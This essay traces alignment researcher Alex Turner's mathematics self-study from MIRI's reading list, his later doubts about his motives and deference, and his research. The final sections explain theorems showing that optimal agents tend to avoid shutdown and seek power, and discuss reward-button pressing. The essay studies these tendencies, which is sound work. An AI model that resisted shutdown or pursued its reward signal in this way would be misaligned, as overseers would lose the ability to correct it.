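# Alex Turner's second thoughts about studying mathematics to prepare for AI alignment research

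## The textbook programme of 2018 and how much of it he remembered

Alex Turner is an AI alignment researcher who began preparing for the field in early 2018 by teaching himself mathematics from textbooks. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, including systems that may become far more capable than the people who build them. When he started, Turner was a second-year doctoral student at Oregon State University, working on a different subject, and by his own account he remembered little formal mathematics or computer science. He took his reading list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that long pursued a mathematical approach to alignment, and he reviewed the books online as he went. He later published second thoughts about how he had studied (2021), why he had studied (2022), and the assumptions behind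 the theorems he had gone on to prove (2024).

### Why MIRI wanted mathematics

MIRI's central line of work was agent foundations, which sought a mathematical account of reasoning, goals and decisions that would hold for any capable agent, however it was built. It was deliberately far from real software. MIRI's researchers thought nobody could yet write a program that would reliably do good in the world, even for an imaginary computer with any finite amount of power. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, explained the strategy using chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess on a large enough machine. No real machine could run it, and almost half a century passed before a computer beat Garry Kasparov, but Shannon had defined perfect play. MIRI wanted to do the same for a safe agent, and Soares did not expect the programming techniques of the day to help much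 at that stage.

The choice of subjects came from particular puzzles. Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code. Before it switches to a new version, it should have very good reason to believe that version will still behave well, and the strongest reason would be a proof. But results going back to Kurt Gödel limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, or that of a system as strong as itself. So deciding when a program can trust its successor becomes a problem in logic.

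Probability matters because every agent acts on incomplete knowledge. Here too MIRI saw a gap in the standard theory, which assumes a reasoner who immediately sees all the logical consequences of what it knows. Soares gave the example of a box with one chute going in, two coming out and a Rube Goldberg machine in between. Someone might know every part of the machine but not have had time to work out which chute a ball will come out of, and ordinary probability theory can't represent that kind of uncertainty.

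MIRI specialised less in analysis, the rigorous theory of limits and continuity behind calculus. A student needs it for probability with infinitely many possible outcomes, and for any theorem about a learning system's long-run behaviour.

### The Research Guide

Louie Helm wrote MIRI's first reading list. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* ("Friendliness" was the older word in these circles for what alignment aims at), he said he had once thought of the problem as one of programming but had come to see it as "mostly a math problem". He told people who asked what to study that they should learn mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the list expanded on that answer.

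Soares was the best example of someone Helm's list had helped. He worked through it in 2013, reviewing the books publicly, and about a year later he was on MIRI's staff and credited the list with starting him on that path. In 2014 he wrote the Research Guide, which MIRI announced as the replacement for Helm's list and promised to update regularly as new lines of research opened.

Helm had gathered whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant. Soares included only what a reader needed to understand the institute's current papers, so he dropped machine learning, numerical analysis and functional programming, among other things. His basics were set theory, computability and logic, probability theory, and probabilistic graphical models (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another). After those came the research topics, each with its own papers: how to build a system that accepts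 correction, how an agent can trust a rewritten version of itself, how to reason under logical uncertainty, what makes a decision rational, how a machine might learn human values, and how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. A final group of subjects, including linear algebra, topology and category theory, was optional.

One reader, who said he was building a general AI in his spare time, objected to the omissions. He argued that real programs depend on simplifications, that a safety theory that ignored them would be useless, and that a standard AI textbook belonged among the basics. Soares agreed that such knowledge would become crucial at some point, but thought the field was nowhere near that point. MIRI later added the textbook near the bottom of the list.

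Soares wrote that perhaps the shortest way to a job at MIRI was to study the guide's material, attend a few local workshops, and then show at a MIRI workshop that one could contribute. He also asked readers not to grind, but to skip what they knew, replace books they disliked, and leave research areas that did not interest them. Turner took up the reading list, but for some years he did not follow this advice.

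### What Turner read

He began with Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, a 1960 book of about a hundred small pages, and finished it in just over a week while taking a heavy load of courses. He read by the fireplace in the early morning and made sure it was the part of the day he looked forward to most. With no degree in mathematics and no teacher, he worried that he might work through the whole guide, turn up at a workshop and find his standards of rigour had been too low all along. To guard against this, he sketched each proof in his head before reading the author's, then saw where his own fell short.

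Turner spent three hours stuck on the proof of Zorn's lemma. The lemma concerns partially ordered sets, in which some elements are above others but many pairs may not be comparable. A chain is a subset in which every two elements are comparable. By the lemma, if every chain has an upper bound (an element of the set at or above all the chain's members), then the set has a maximal element, one with nothing above it.

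The idea of the proof is to start with an empty chain and keep adding elements until no more will fit. Any upper bound of the finished chain must be maximal, because an element above it would have fitted too. The difficulty is that adding elements may take more than any finite number of steps. Halmos avoids this process by defining a "tower" as a collection of chains that contains the empty chain, a one-element extension of each member that can be extended, and the union of any nested family of its members. He then shows that the union of all the chains in the smallest tower is a chain that cannot be extended.

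Turner understood what the lemma meant, knew the concepts involved and had read other versions of the proof, but he still could not follow it. On the bus home from his classes, he decided that he was going to understand it, and he did. He then wrote his own version, which he thought was a little better than the book's.

Turner was not the only reader who had trouble with this proof. In *Book Review*, Soares, under the username So8res (2013), had called the same book "rather basic" for someone with his background, but a commenter there picked out this proof as the trickiest part and posted a sketch of it to help others. Soares was also unsure how useful raw set theory was in AI research, a doubt that bears more directly on Turner's project, and guessed that logic, model theory and provability mattered more. He still kept set theory as a starting point when he wrote the Research Guide, because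 most of modern mathematics is formalised in it.

Turner reviewed the textbooks in the order he read them, in a series called "Becoming Stronger". After Halmos he read *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook at issue in the dispute over the guide. He then read books on linear algebra and statistics, the first volume of Terence Tao's *Analysis*, a standard text on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding some of its actions, so that it takes them more often), Tao's second volume, and *Computability and Logic*. He finished about a book a month in the first few months of 2018, then moved more slowly through topology, functional analysis, Euclid and economics. The reinforcement learning book was not in Soares's original guide, so Turner was already adding his own choices to MIRI's.

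### The internship

In January 2018, at most a few weeks after he began the reading, Turner came across a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The centre wanted applicants with a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner doubted that he could compete, and by his account he had not yet read any results in AI safety. He applied mainly to learn where to direct his effort.

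So he opened "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 29-page survey from 2016 of practical research questions, picked the problem that interested him most and thought about it for some twenty minutes. He came up with an idea he called whitelist learning, in which a system learns which kinds of change to the world are acceptable and avoids causing any others. He assumed that someone had already had the idea or that it had an obvious flaw, and he tried hard to find problems with it. When he found none, he wrote code and ran experiments, which supported the idea. The centre accepted him. He then changed advisers and moved his doctorate to AI safety, at some risk to his funding.

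Until then Turner had told himself that he would have to labour and study for years before he was worthy of working on the problem. The acceptance is good evidence against that, because he had read almost nothing in the field and still produced a proposal that an established group thought worth a summer.

It is weaker evidence for anything broader. The twenty minutes cover only the idea, not the criticism, coding and experiments that followed, and he already had more than a year of doctoral training. An internship offer also reflects a person's promise, so it doesn't settle whether the idea was good. And what he lacked in January was knowledge of AI safety papers, which leaves open whether he needed the mathematics later, when he went on to prove theorems.

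### What stayed with him

In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, Turner (2021) looked back on the programme three years after he began it and remembered the first months as "a dream". Then he injured his wrists typing up his thoughts on how to limit an AI system's impact on the world. His wrists took two years to heal, and he became somewhat depressed and read less. For a long time he blamed the injury for his fading love of textbooks. Late in 2020 he came to think it had faded because he had been forgetting nearly everything he read and some part of him had noticed.

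Turner could still write proofs and read mathematical notation fairly quickly, though he thought his studies had begun to yield smaller gains in these skills at about the time he hurt himself. He had forgotten most of the definitions and theorems, and estimated that he had lost about 95 per cent of the content. When he returned to a graph theory textbook four months after reading a third of it, he barely recognised the material, even though he had done dozens of exercises and thought about why each definition took the form it did. Real analysis was the exception. He remained fluent in it, which he attributed to using it regularly in his research.

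His most painful example came from an interview in early 2020, where he had to find the integral of x log x. The standard method is integration by parts, which school calculus courses teach and which rests on the formula ∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du. Taking u = log x and dv = x dx gives

∫ x log x dx = ½x² log x − ∫ ½x dx = ½x² log x − ¼x² + C.

Turner was stumped and failed the interview, although he had revised calculus only the previous spring. Afterwards he went back to algebraic topology, functional analysis and representation theory, a choice he wrote about sarcastically in the post.

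Turner thought he had understood the method but could not recall it under pressure. One reader of the post disagreed. This reader had forgotten the formula years before, but on seeing the problem started from x² log x, noticed that its derivative is twice the target plus an extra x, and corrected the guess by halving it and subtracting ¼x². On this view, someone with a good enough feel for differentiation doesn't need the formula, and Turner had lacked depth of understanding more than memory. One failed interview question is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 95 per cent figure is also an impression, and Turner had just concluded that his introspection about the same period had misled him for a year or more. The contrast with real analysis is better evidence, because he had the same study habits and remembered the real analysis he used.

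### The remedies

The advice Turner ranked first was spaced repetition, which means reviewing flashcards at intervals that lengthen after each correct answer. At college he had used a flashcard program called Anki to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days, and to earn an A in an upper-level French class with no other study. He had not used the method for mathematics because he had once tried and failed to memorise dozens of lines of pseudocode that way.

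When he wrote the post, he had been using Anki for mathematics for 71 days. He had about 900 cards and estimated that he reviewed them for around 30 minutes a day, although Anki's chart showed an average of 12 minutes for each day he studied. (Another user suggested that Anki undercounts because it times only the front of the card.) A year later, he reported that he had reviewed on 362 of 365 days, for about 19 minutes a day by Anki's count, and thought it well worth the time.

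Besides definitions, he recommended making cards with small problems that one can solve in one's head and cards that call for a step in a short proof, so that each review exercises the idea. In a later edit, he admitted that the representation theory cards he had given as good examples were too long and that he had forgotten them. By then he favoured short sentences with a few words blanked out.

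Readers disagreed about this advice more than about the rest. One reviewer of *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* endorsed the other four pieces of advice but had failed several times to build this habit, despite adjusting each time for what had gone wrong before. Another reader, after a year of full-time self-study, had found that he often forgot the facts on his cards but didn't need cards to remember what he understood deeply. Turner replied that he saw no conflict, because he tried to understand an idea first and then used the cards to make himself keep using it. All of these accounts, including Turner's, are reports of personal experience, and nobody in the discussion compared what the same person retained with and without cards.

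Turner's other remedies concerned which books he read and how. He now read several at once, in different subjects, so that he had time to absorb a new idea before the next chapter built on it. A friend had advised this early on, but he had ignored it. When he wrote the post, he was alternating between a text on quantum computation, a broad survey of higher mathematics and a physics book that he described as ridiculously easy.

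Turner also chose the easy book deliberately. He thought that someone who starts quantum mechanics without linear algebra, and so has to learn the algebra, learn the theory's postulates and connect both to the physical world all at once, needs more effort than learning each separately would take. It is quicker to get a rough picture from an easy book and add the mathematics later, so as to be confused about only one thing at a time. He had known this advice too but had not applied it. Related advice was to accept approximate models. In 2019 he had abandoned a high-school chemistry book in its second chapter because he read in it that its picture of electrons circling the nucleus was wrong, and he could not work out the correct one.

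He also gave up finishing books. He headed this part with the claim that completing a whole textbook is usually "a big waste of time", an objection to full coverage rather than to the mathematics. He argued that important concepts recur, so a reader who has missed one will find out, and that most of the benefit comes from perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of the concepts and exercises. He admitted that he had finished books partly because a list of ten completed textbooks looks good on a résumé. One reader pointed out that the exercises people skip tend to be the hardest, and that nothing guarantees the easier ones are the ones that matter. Turner suggested a mechanical rule, such as doing every fifth exercise and reading the rest.

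He thought that these lessons might have doubled what he got from his studies. His complaint was about his method, and he had no thought of stopping. Now that he was retaining the content, he loved textbooks again and read them for about an hour a day. He made Anki cards on measure theory, ring theory and quantum mechanics, along with bits of taxonomy and epidemiology. His answer to whether he would ever use some of this mathematics in his research was "Probably not. Doesn't matter." With Anki, it took little effort to remember.

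In the comments he mentioned one other way of studying, starting from the papers one wants to understand and working backwards to the concepts they require, so that no reading is wasted. This sounded very sensible to him, but he had not tried it yet.

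## The 2022 retrospective on motives and deference

In 2021 Turner had mostly criticised how he read his textbooks, but the following year, as he finished his doctorate, he turned to his reasons for reading them. *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022) covers his mistakes from the last four years of the six-year doctorate. He left out the first two years because, he said, including them would make the list far too long. He also noted when he recognised each mistake, which was late in the doctorate. He recognised one by the summer of 2021, another probably in that year, and the rest in the spring of 2022, shortly before he wrote.

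### The debt and the prerequisites

By summer 2021, Turner had seen that his mistake was trying to catch up with other alignment researchers. He had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano. All three knew facts and laws from many fields, such as general relativity, thermodynamics and information theory. Turner studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he wanted to know the answers, but also because he felt he would be "in the red" until he knew as much as they did.

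Turner came to think that he had been measuring the wrong thing. He wanted to be more rational, which for him meant weighing evidence well and knowing where to look next in an unfamiliar area, and no amount of facts or concepts is equivalent to that. He believed he could have caught the mistake in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself. But a list of prerequisites gave him a clear and immediate way to improve, and he would have felt adrift without one. He said there was no "tech tree" for rationality, meaning a fixed order of skills in which each unlocks the next, as in a strategy game. Exercises helped, but doing them in sequence wasn't enough.

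MIRI's Research Guide, which lists basic subjects followed by research topics, looks rather like a tech tree, but Turner did not name it in the post or say that following it had been a mistake. He did not say that the mathematics was useless, either. He included "I learned a lot of math" in his list of things he was proud of, and remarked that he had felt sheepish and insecure about it at first. He did not mention how much of it he had forgotten, which had been his main complaint the year before.

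### Defensible writing and comfortable theorems

When Turner started in alignment, he felt insecure about his credentials. As far as he remembered, he decided to become respected first, because other people's feedback was a better guide at the time than his own taste. That seems a reasonable plan for a beginner, but he kept wanting respect after that reason no longer applied. He worried about winning arguments and about upvotes on LessWrong, the forum where he published. He feared leaving a small gap that a commenter would use to tear down the whole post. He didn't see this clearly until spring 2022.

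Turner illustrated the change with a decision he had made a few months earlier. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, had brought him the beginnings of what became shard theory. Pope started by asking why neuroscientists don't "wirehead" themselves (stimulate their own brains' reward circuits directly). Evolution can't have prepared people for that temptation, yet they mostly resist it, and it would be good if AI systems generalised that well.

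After a few days Turner noticed that he intuitively agreed with Pope, but had been stopping himself from thinking so because believing that anyone could solve alignment seemed insufficiently sceptical. He put the chance that the idea led fairly directly to a solution at about 5 per cent, and decided that this was worth a 95 per cent chance of looking a little silly. Previously, he would have told himself to work out the missing parts first, an attitude he now called "cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism".

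The mistake most closely related to Turner's mathematical work had less to do with other people. In the summer of 2019, on the grass at Berkeley, the researcher Daniel Filan advised him to put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable because he expected not to know where in the diagram to put the failures he had read about, such as those of embedded agency, the guide's topic, in which an agent reasons about a world that contains it. It seemed more sensible to him to read more papers and let his views improve on their own.

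By spring 2022 he thought this had been a rationalisation. In his view, nobody ever feels ready for such an exercise, and he should have done it anyway. Instead he had kept working on problems with clear boundaries, "because it felt good to knock out new theorems". He considered this a mistake whether or not the theorems were useful, and wished he had left his two main research topics, impact measures and power-seeking, much earlier.

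A person can tell when they have proved a theorem or finished a textbook chapter, but not when they have completed a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner did not draw the parallel between theorems and textbook chapters himself, but this is the closest the post comes to criticizing mathematics as preparation. A student can spend years mastering well-defined material and use it to put off a vaguer question that matters more. His evidence that he did this is one remembered conversation and his memory of how he felt, and he couldn't know whether drawing a diagram in 2019 would have changed his research. Still, he was describing a colleague's suggestion that he had declined, which is easier to remember accurately than a motive.

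### People and framings

Turner also said he realized in spring 2022 that he had deferred too much to high-status people. When a comment by such a person confused him, he used to assume he was misreading it and gloss over the confusing part. If asked, he would have agreed that this kind of modesty is unproductive, but he never had the thought that such a person's claim was obviously wrong.

To show what had changed, Turner described reading an account of Ivan Pavlov's experiments that said dogs are "hard-wired" to salivate whenever they see food. He doubted this, because the dog's brain would then need an inborn way to recognize food by sight. In about eight minutes he found Pavlov's own lectures, which described an experiment by a Dr Zitovich. Zitovich had raised puppies on only milk for a long time, and they produced no saliva when he showed them bread or meat.

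Turner's eight minutes were worthwhile because they refuted the claim as the account stated it, but another reader, who had a new puppy, had to point out that a weaker claim could still be true. A dog might be born with a link between recognising food and salivating, and still have to learn which things are food. The milk-fed puppies had not learned that bread was food, so the experiment couldn't test the link. Turner replied that he doubted genes could specify a neuron for "food", though he thought they could probably set up a predictor of salivation that learns from whether the dog actually salivates.

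Believing a claim because of who makes it is different from accepting a framing of a problem. A student can check everything a senior researcher writes without ever asking whether the categories they both use are the right ones. Turner's remarks about status concern particular claims by particular people. The evidence that he had also absorbed a framing is his account of losing hope in older research. After he adopted Pope's theory, he suddenly felt worse about other approaches to alignment, including his own method for limiting an AI system's side effects, although he had no specific new objection to any of them. He guessed in the post that he had been hiding his confusion from himself and could admit it only once he had a different reason for hope.

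In the comments, he kept that explanation but added a second. Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, which means finding a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue it. Turner now thought much of the reasoning built on this division was inappropriate. A phrase such as "get the AI to care about a robust outer objective" had once seemed short and descriptive to him, but it became long and confused when he restated it in his new terms.

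Pope connected framings with status in a comment on *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. Turner himself did not say that he had accepted the division because of who used it. Pope wrote that long-standing alignment researchers have status on LessWrong, so newcomers drift towards imitating and impressing them. Newcomers try to think in the senior researchers' terms and make their work defensible in those terms, which affects what they say and what they are able to think. A junior person who notices a simple mistake may assume that the senior person is right, or may imagine a subtler mistake to avoid being insulting. Pope said his own thinking improved once he grasped that high-status researchers can be wrong about alignment in large and obvious ways.

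Pope had a stake in this, because he was offering a rival framing. He also thought that working in other people's terms could never be as efficient as working in one's own. That is too strong, since researchers who share terms can check and extend each other's results. But his account does explain how someone could read critically for years and still divide the problem the way other people had.

Deference explains less about why Turner studied the textbooks. The debt he felt came from wanting to emulate Yudkowsky, and a person can want to know as much as Yudkowsky does without taking his word for anything.

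### Whether bad reasons spoil good study

One commenter accepted that Turner's motive had been poor but was not convinced that the studying itself was wrong. The commenter mentioned the old ideal of scholarship, in which someone who learns enough sciences begins to see how they connect, and recalled another researcher's view that alignment work takes real depth in some fields. Turner replied that he had no complaint about his actions, but "I did them for the wrong reasons". He said this mattered because of how those reasons later affected him.

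Turner explains his motives much as one would explain a reinforcement learning system. He wanted to be like Yudkowsky, so he learned mathematics. People on LessWrong praised him for it, and the praise activated the parts of his brain that respond to social reward. The brain then works out which earlier thoughts led to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and strengthens them. One of those thoughts was the wish to be like Yudkowsky, so each round of study and praise made him a little more likely to act on that wish again. He thought his wish for respect had grown in the same way, until he cared more about being respected and less about solving alignment or becoming more capable.

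If this is right, two people could read the same book and get the same praise but change in different ways, because the praise would strengthen whatever had motivated each of them to read. That is a good reason to care about motives even when the reading list is sound. But Turner inferred this from his own model of how people learn, and he had no measurements showing that it happened to him. By the same logic, the praise should also have strengthened his curiosity, since he had studied partly because he wanted to know the answers, and it is unclear from his explanation which motive would gain more.

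It is also unclear how lasting the harm was. Turner said he fixed many of the listed mistakes within a single spring, which suggests that habits formed over four years were not so hard to change. But he still felt the urge to make himself defensible and was working to get rid of it.

His introspection also calls for some caution. He had already changed his explanation for his fading love of textbooks once, and in 2022 he gave a new account of the low period after his wrist injury. He had been living in a story about a bright-eyed upstart alignment researcher who was learning fast. When he could no longer type, the story broke, and he felt that nothing would now go as it should. He probably realized this in 2021, and he advised readers not to live by such narratives. All these explanations may be partly true. However, one reader suspected that people can't do without narratives, and that in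 five years Turner might write another post saying he had only hidden his from himself. Turner replied that he had had much the same thought several times but wasn't very worried.

Another reader wanted to catch up with the better thinkers on LessWrong to contribute more, and asked whether Turner would also advise against that. He said the aim might be a good one if the reader was excited about gaining skills that others already had, but was probably toxic if the reader felt worthless for lacking them. He also suggested simply trying to contribute and seeing what happened.

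Shlegeris, one of the three people Turner had tried to match, replied that he felt rather bad about some of his own related actions. He loves science and enjoys finding analogies between it and his research. But he guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have helped him more per hour, and that he had spent the time on science largely because it was exciting. He knew more science than Christiano, who knew far more computer science. Whenever Shlegeris offered him a scientific analogy, Christiano would reply, roughly, that he already knew the point from applied mathematics or computer science. Soares, the author of the Research Guide, had told Shlegeris that learning a lot of physics hadn't helped his research much.

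Shlegeris, one of Turner's role models, doubted the value of part of the broad knowledge Turner had envied. His doubts were about science, and his reasoning supports studying at least some mathematics. He would tell a young person to lean towards subjects that seem relevant to their long-term goals, and to spend some time on whatever excites them, because people learn what excites them much more efficiently. He did not want people with no particular interest in science to study it because they feared being judged.

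### The case for deferring early

The longest defence of Turner's younger self came from a commenter who thought he was being too hard on himself. The commenter saw the social mistakes as a normal part of a doctorate, and noticing them near the end as a predictable step in going from student to independent researcher. The commenter worried that beginners who read the list would refuse from the start to catch up with anyone or defer to anyone.

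The commenter argues that students should defer to experts more at first and gradually less. When a student finds an expert's claim confusing, either the student has misunderstood or the expert is wrong. Early in the commenter's doctorate, misunderstanding was usually the more likely explanation. By the end, with more experience, confusion was more often a sign that the commenter had spotted someone else's error.

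The commenter also questioned Turner's contrast between rationality and a "bag of facts". Being good at alignment research differs from being rational, and after years of work the field should have some established knowledge that newcomers need to learn. If so, trying to match its productive researchers is a fairly good way to find that knowledge. On this view, even the episode with Pope was a success, because Turner had built credibility by being careful and then used it on an idea he thought worth the risk.

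I find the argument about odds persuasive for a subject like textbook mathematics.

When Turner was stuck on Halmos's proof of Zorn's lemma, he correctly assumed that the mistake was his, but he kept working until he understood the proof. When comments by high-status people confused him, he made the same assumption and moved on. Beginners who are probably wrong still have good reason to find their error, so the case for early deference doesn't justify skipping the confusing parts. The case for deference is also weaker in a young field, where experts have fewer settled results to rely on. The commenter allowed for this, and wondered whether alignment had gained much of its established knowledge only during Turner's doctorate.

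Some deference is unavoidable at any stage. *Tools for deferring gracefully* illustrates this with questions such as whether to floss, whether safe AI is feasible and what to work on to reduce existential risk. A person might begin to become an expert on one such question each month or year, but has to rely on others for the rest. The essay also warns that people who copy one another's judgements can all fail together, and that their agreement can make an open question look settled. It adds that deference can cut people off from their own motivation. This last danger is the closest to Turner's account of studying to pay off a debt.

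Turner was not alone in regretting deference. In *my mistakes on the path to impact*, a member of the effective altruism community, a neighbouring movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, recalled that its main message from about 2015 to 2019 was to distrust one's own judgement and defer, but that nobody explained how or to whom. The writer did many things just because the community approved of them, without working out how much good they would do or how much there was to learn from them. A student following the commenter's advice to "defer more at first" would still need to know which people to trust and on which questions.

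### Help from Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky congratulated Turner in the comments on having made some progress. Turner thanked him, because some of the sudden improvement that spring had come from reading Yudkowsky's fiction, a long serial written as forum posts. The passage that struck him describes a character whose thoughts don't go round in circles. Whenever this character thinks the same thing two or three times, he stops and asks himself why the thought hasn't settled. Turner said the passage made him realise how many easy improvements he could make to his own thinking, and he began to take serious notes.

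Turner learned to defer less from one of the people he had most wanted to resemble, but he took from the story a habit he could try out for himself rather than a conclusion to accept on trust. One reader complained that Yudkowsky's congratulations sounded like something from a cult. When another reader asked what Turner did when he was stuck on a problem, he listed more than twenty tactics. One was to imagine what Yudkowsky, Pope or another researcher he knew well would say. Two others were to ask whether what he was reading was relevant to his goals, and whether he had the prerequisites for the problem.

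## From theorems to experiments on neural networks

Turner's research kept his real analysis fresh, and most of that research went into two projects. One was a method for keeping an AI system from having large side effects, and the other was a theory of when gaining power is the best way to earn reward. At the end of 2022 he moved to experiments on neural networks.

### Penalising side effects

The whitelist idea that won Turner his internship was his first attempt at the side-effects problem. It is hard to specify everything people want from, say, a cleaning robot. Penalising drastic actions seemed easier, but that requires a definition of "drastic". Earlier researchers had measured how much an action changes the state of the world. Turner instead proposed that an event has an impact on an agent if it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. By this definition, a bomb that explodes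 in an empty desert has no impact on anyone if it doesn't affect their plans, even though it moves a lot of sand.

He turned this into a method called attainable utility preservation. The system has a main task and some randomly generated objectives, and it receives a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue those objectives. The method worked in small grid worlds, where one test was to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. In 2020 Turner showed that the method also worked in a large, chaotic game, with only a single random objective. The system had to destroy red dots and leave fragile green patterns alone, although its reward included no explicit penalty for damaging them.

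Yet in 2022 he called the method "pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the full range of human abilities. His main reason was that the method only changes the reward function, and nobody knew how to use a reward function to train a system that reliably cares about leaving vases intact. Anyone who did could build far more exciting things than a cautious agent. He also thought people would want an advanced system to do something really important, and that the penalty would probably make systems much less competitive.

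One researcher replied that the penalty would make some real systems safer, and that a tool can be useful without solving every problem. That is a fair defence of the method for modest uses, but it doesn't address Turner's main reason.

By October 2024 Turner had another reason to think the work was dated. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and simulated games, but it came from language models. A robot run by a language model would be unlikely to break a vase by taking "clean the room" too literally. He still thought the penalty might one day get language-model agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, though it would be unnecessary if asking them to check were enough.

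### Power as a number

The second project started from a claim known as instrumental convergence, that some actions, such as staying alive or gaining resources, help with almost any goal. In 2019 Turner felt sure that it could be proved. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied it in Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function R gives every state a number. They defined the power an agent has in state s as

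POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s,γ) − R(s)]

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. V*(s,γ) is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in s and follows the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. The weights on the later steps, γ, γ², γ³, …, add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

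Suppose that from s the agent can move to any of k other states and must then stay there, and that each state's reward is an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent moves to a state with reward r, it collects γr + γ²r + …, which comes to rγ/(1−γ). The scaling factor cancels everything except r. The agent does best by choosing the state with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected value of the largest of k random numbers. The largest is below x only if all k are, which has probability xᵏ, and therefore

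POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1).

One option gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4. Each extra option adds power, but less than the one before.

### The 2021 theorem

These values depend on how likely each reward function is. If all the reward lies in the state an agent enters when someone switches it off, that state has the most POWER. Turner and his co-authors dealt with this by considering every way of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states.

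For example, an agent might shut down for good, or stay on and settle in state A or state B. If only one of these three final states has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, staying on is best in two of the three cases. For any rewards, if shutting down is best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with A's makes staying on best. The swap never turns two different arrangements of rewards into the same one, so the arrangements that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour staying on.

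The paper's main theorem, in the version accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, extends this argument to agents that maximise long-run average reward. Suppose that one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and that neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. Shutdown often leads to a single state with no way out, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Most reward functions also make it optimal to avoid dying in the video game Pac-Man, although most of those functions look nothing like the game's score. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guaranteed share in a small example from half of the rearrangements to three-quarters.

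"Most" here counts every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues pointed out that designers don't choose rewards that way, since they usually try to specify good ones, although it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking.

Turner needed a good part of his reading for this paper. It draws on linear algebra, probability, analysis and the theory of reinforcement learning, all of which he had studied in 2018, and on a little group theory. The paper represents a reward function as a vector with one entry for each state, and a policy's value as the product of that vector with another that records how often the policy visits each state. Permutation matrices shuffle the rewards, and a continuity result connects the long-run case, γ = 1, to discount rates close to 1. The paper matches MIRI's Research Guide less closely. Linear algebra was optional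 in the guide and reinforcement learning was absent, while the computability and logic among its basics are not visibly used in the paper's main text.

Turner doubted the value of the work even as he finished it. When he wrote in 2022 that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier, a researcher who had also given up on impact measures asked why. Turner replied that the work was better than nothing, but it didn't seem realistic to him that someone would look back and say alignment might not have been solved without it. He admitted that one can belittle almost any research this way, but thought the test was fair in this case.

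The researcher found the story plausible. Others might build on the theory to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or whose incentive is limited to safe options. The paper was also useful for persuading machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. The commenter had often sent it to colleagues at DeepMind because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay.

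### Whether reward is a goal

Turner was happy and proud when he looked back on his thesis and the 281 theorems he had proved, and he described the work as "effectively wielding the math I had learned". But by October 2024 he thought the papers were mistaken to treat reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, so that it would stop misleading people into using optimal policies to forecast what reinforcement learning will produce.

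He had set out his objection in a 2022 essay, after many conversations in which Quintin Pope challenged his assumptions. In the training methods he was discussing, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust a network, making it more likely to act in certain ways in certain situations. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press it. Its training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

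Turner knew of theorems guaranteeing that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. He argued that their conditions fail in the real world, where a system that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. If those conditions held for people and a sufficiently rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, everyone would have to travel there and take it.

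Checking the proofs could not have exposed this error. The theorems assume a policy that is optimal for R, and the proofs establish only what follows from that assumption, not whether training produces a system that pursues what R rewards. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner connected the theorems to intelligent agents in a single step, by adopting optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization of 'highly intelligent agents'".

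Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected their main conclusions to hold anyway. A system that falls short of the highest reward can still be trying to get it. Turner later made the separate point that a system may be trying to do something other than maximize reward.

He had held this belief throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. The reinforcement learning textbook he read in 2018 defines the subject as learning to act so as to maximise a numerical reward signal, and he quoted that definition near the start of the 2022 essay as an example of what he now rejected. More mathematics of the same kind would probably not have helped, because his mistake was in how he interpreted the symbols.

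Readers disagreed about how widespread the mistake was. One admitted to making it, but another complained that Turner was assuming everyone else had reasoned as carelessly as he once did. A third agreed that trained policies probably aren't purely optimising anything, but pointed out that training does search for policies that get a lot of reward.

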